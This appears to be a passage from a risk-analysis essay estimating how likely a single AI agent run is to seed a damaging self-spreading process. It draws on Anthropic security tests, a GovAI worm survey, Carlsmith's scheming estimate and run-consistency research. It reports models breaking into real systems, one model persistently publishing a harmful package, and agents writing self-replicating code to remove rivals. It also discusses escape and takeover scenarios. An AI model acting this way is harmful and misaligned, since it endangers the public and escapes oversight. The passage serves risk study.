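The results differ by a factor of 50,000, and nearly all of the difference comes from the chance that a run seeds a process. Nobody has measured this chance. An agent that fits any of the three rows would probably pass a million-run safety test without seeding a process.

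Most take-offs would also stay small. Suppose one in ten caused at least $1 billion in damage, and larger losses followed a power law with an α of 1. In the middle row, damage from a single event would then pass $1 billion about every 33 years, $100 billion every 3,300 years and $10 trillion every 330,000 years. With an α of 0.5, it would pass $100 billion about every 330 years and $10 trillion every 3,300 years. These figures assume that the power law holds even for the largest losses, but it may stop holding at much smaller ones, for example because there are too few vulnerable computers.

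The calculation also leaves out how much runs have in common. Millions of them may use the same model, so a flaw in that model affects them all. Suppose that in one year out of a hundred, the model in use has a 1-in-100-million chance per run of seeding a process, and in the other years it has no chance. The long-run average would still be 0.3 take-offs a year, as in the middle row, but about 30 would happen in the bad year and none in the other 99. A long period without take-offs would then be little reassurance about the next model.

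### Why six runs in 141,006 is not a general rate

Anthropic's first review of its security tests found that models had broken into real organizations' systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This might serve as a rate for the calculation. If that rate held across 10 billion runs a year, there would be more than 400,000 break-ins annually.

The rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because all of these runs were security tests. In the six runs, the model had unintended internet access and instructions to attack a target, with no limits on where it could look. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public versions would have blocked the behavior. Four of the six runs came from the one exercise whose fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, so the count might have been two if the name had been different.

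More importantly, a break-in is not a seeding act, and the review reported no process that could spread by itself. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, statisticians often use 3/n as the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability. Here that limit is about one in 47,000, which would still allow more than 200,000 seeding acts in 10 billion runs. Ruling out the middle row of the table this way would take about 30 billion test runs.

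The review could also mislead in the other direction, because agents in ordinary use are often deliberately given internet access and real passwords, and far fewer people may be reading what they do.

### GovAI's survey of worm risk

Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate one part of the risk by asking experts. Their GovAI report focuses on worms that destroy or encrypt data. They identify finding what they call an "elite exploit" as the main obstacle to making such a worm. An elite exploit needs no action by the user, gives extensive remote control of a computer, and works on widely used software. WannaCry and NotPetya both used one called EternalBlue.

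Between July 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents. Respondents estimated the risk if AI stopped improving, and the risk if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The second scenario assumed that anyone could download the AI models and use them without safeguards.

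In the second scenario, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti describe their figures as order-of-magnitude guides. The respondents disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are.

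The survey suggests one reason to doubt that the low recent losses Johansmeyer reports will continue. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Security then improved, and the recent major worms have come from governments. If losses fell because few people could still find the software flaws that worms exploit, AI that finds them could cause losses to rise again.

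The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the second scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say both forecasts "now appear conservative" because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model is much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They do not think AI had reached that level when they wrote, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it.

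All of this evidence concerns people who want to use AI to help them release a worm. It suggests that AI may soon be skilled enough to carry out a very damaging seeding act, but not that an agent with an ordinary task would commit one.

### Does the goal have to outlast the run?

A catastrophe at any of the three thresholds does not logically require a goal that lasts across runs. A process that can spread and do harm by itself can continue whether or not the agent that started it still has a goal. Such a goal could still make catastrophe much more likely, because an AI that keeps acting can wait for a good moment, try again after a failure and respond to defenders.

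In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human model, trained with common methods on long and varied tasks, would perform well in training partly to gain power later. He also notes that a model interested only in its reward for the current episode might try to escape or take over to get it, especially if the episode is long. On his account, then, a model could cause serious harm even if its goals don't extend past the run.

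Hägele and colleagues expect AI to cause accidents more than to pursue lasting plans. They had models attempt the same questions and coding tasks at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that varied between attempts. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same task. In one family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

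Inconsistency between runs is much less reassuring about a seeding act than about a long-term plan, because a plan across many runs fails if each run does something different, while a seeding act needs only one run to go wrong. In one test, the researchers averaged several answers to the same question, and the varying part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone. For example, a worm released in one run stays released even if the agent releases nothing in nine others.

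The study has important limits because the most capable models it tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train models on badly specified objectives, consistent errors could dominate as models improve. One run isn't enough to measure consistency, but Claude Mythos 5's long effort to publish its harmful package shows that a newer model can be persistent with no aim beyond its assigned task.

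### How much skill and purpose the run would need

How much the agent must intend depends on the type of seeding act. A working worm has many parts that must function together, so unrelated mistakes would almost never produce one. The agent would have to intend to make something that copies itself, though it could badly misjudge how far the copies would spread, as Morris did. Its reason could be narrow. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting translation tasks, agents wrote self-replicating code just to get rivals out of the way.

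Cascades and feedback loops require much less. An agent could start one by changing an ordinary setting on a trading program or a power plant, without knowing that anything was wrong.

The table gives rough judgments based on the historical cases.

| Seeding act | Skill needed | Purpose needed within the run | Highest threshold within plausible reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad setting in a market or power grid | Low | Only the assigned task | $1 billion |
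| A worm that uses a leaked exploit | Moderate | Making something that copies itself | $1 billion, perhaps more |
| A destructive worm with a new elite exploit | Very high | Making something that copies itself and ruins data | $100 billion |
| A false military alarm | Depends on access | Possibly only the assigned task | 10 million deaths, if others respond with force |
| An accident with a virus that a laboratory already stores | Low, but people or machines must handle the virus | Only the assigned task | 10 million deaths, if the virus is deadly and spreads well |

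The harmful acts an agent could most easily commit by mistake depend heavily on dangers that people have already created, such as an overloaded grid, weapons ready to fire or a stored virus. An agent connected to none of these would need much more skill to do comparable harm. It therefore seems plausible that one run with no harmful goal could cause $1 billion in harm. The most likely route to $100 billion is a destructive worm, which requires great skill and a willingness to do damage, if only during the run. Reaching the highest threshold probably requires a disease outbreak or a war, and most agents today have no direct way to start either.

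Longer runs would weaken these distinctions. An agent that works for an hour has little time to find a new exploit or gain access to a laboratory's systems. One that works for several weeks could do both and wait for a good opportunity. A goal confined to that run would therefore allow much of the planning that people usually associate with a goal held across many runs.
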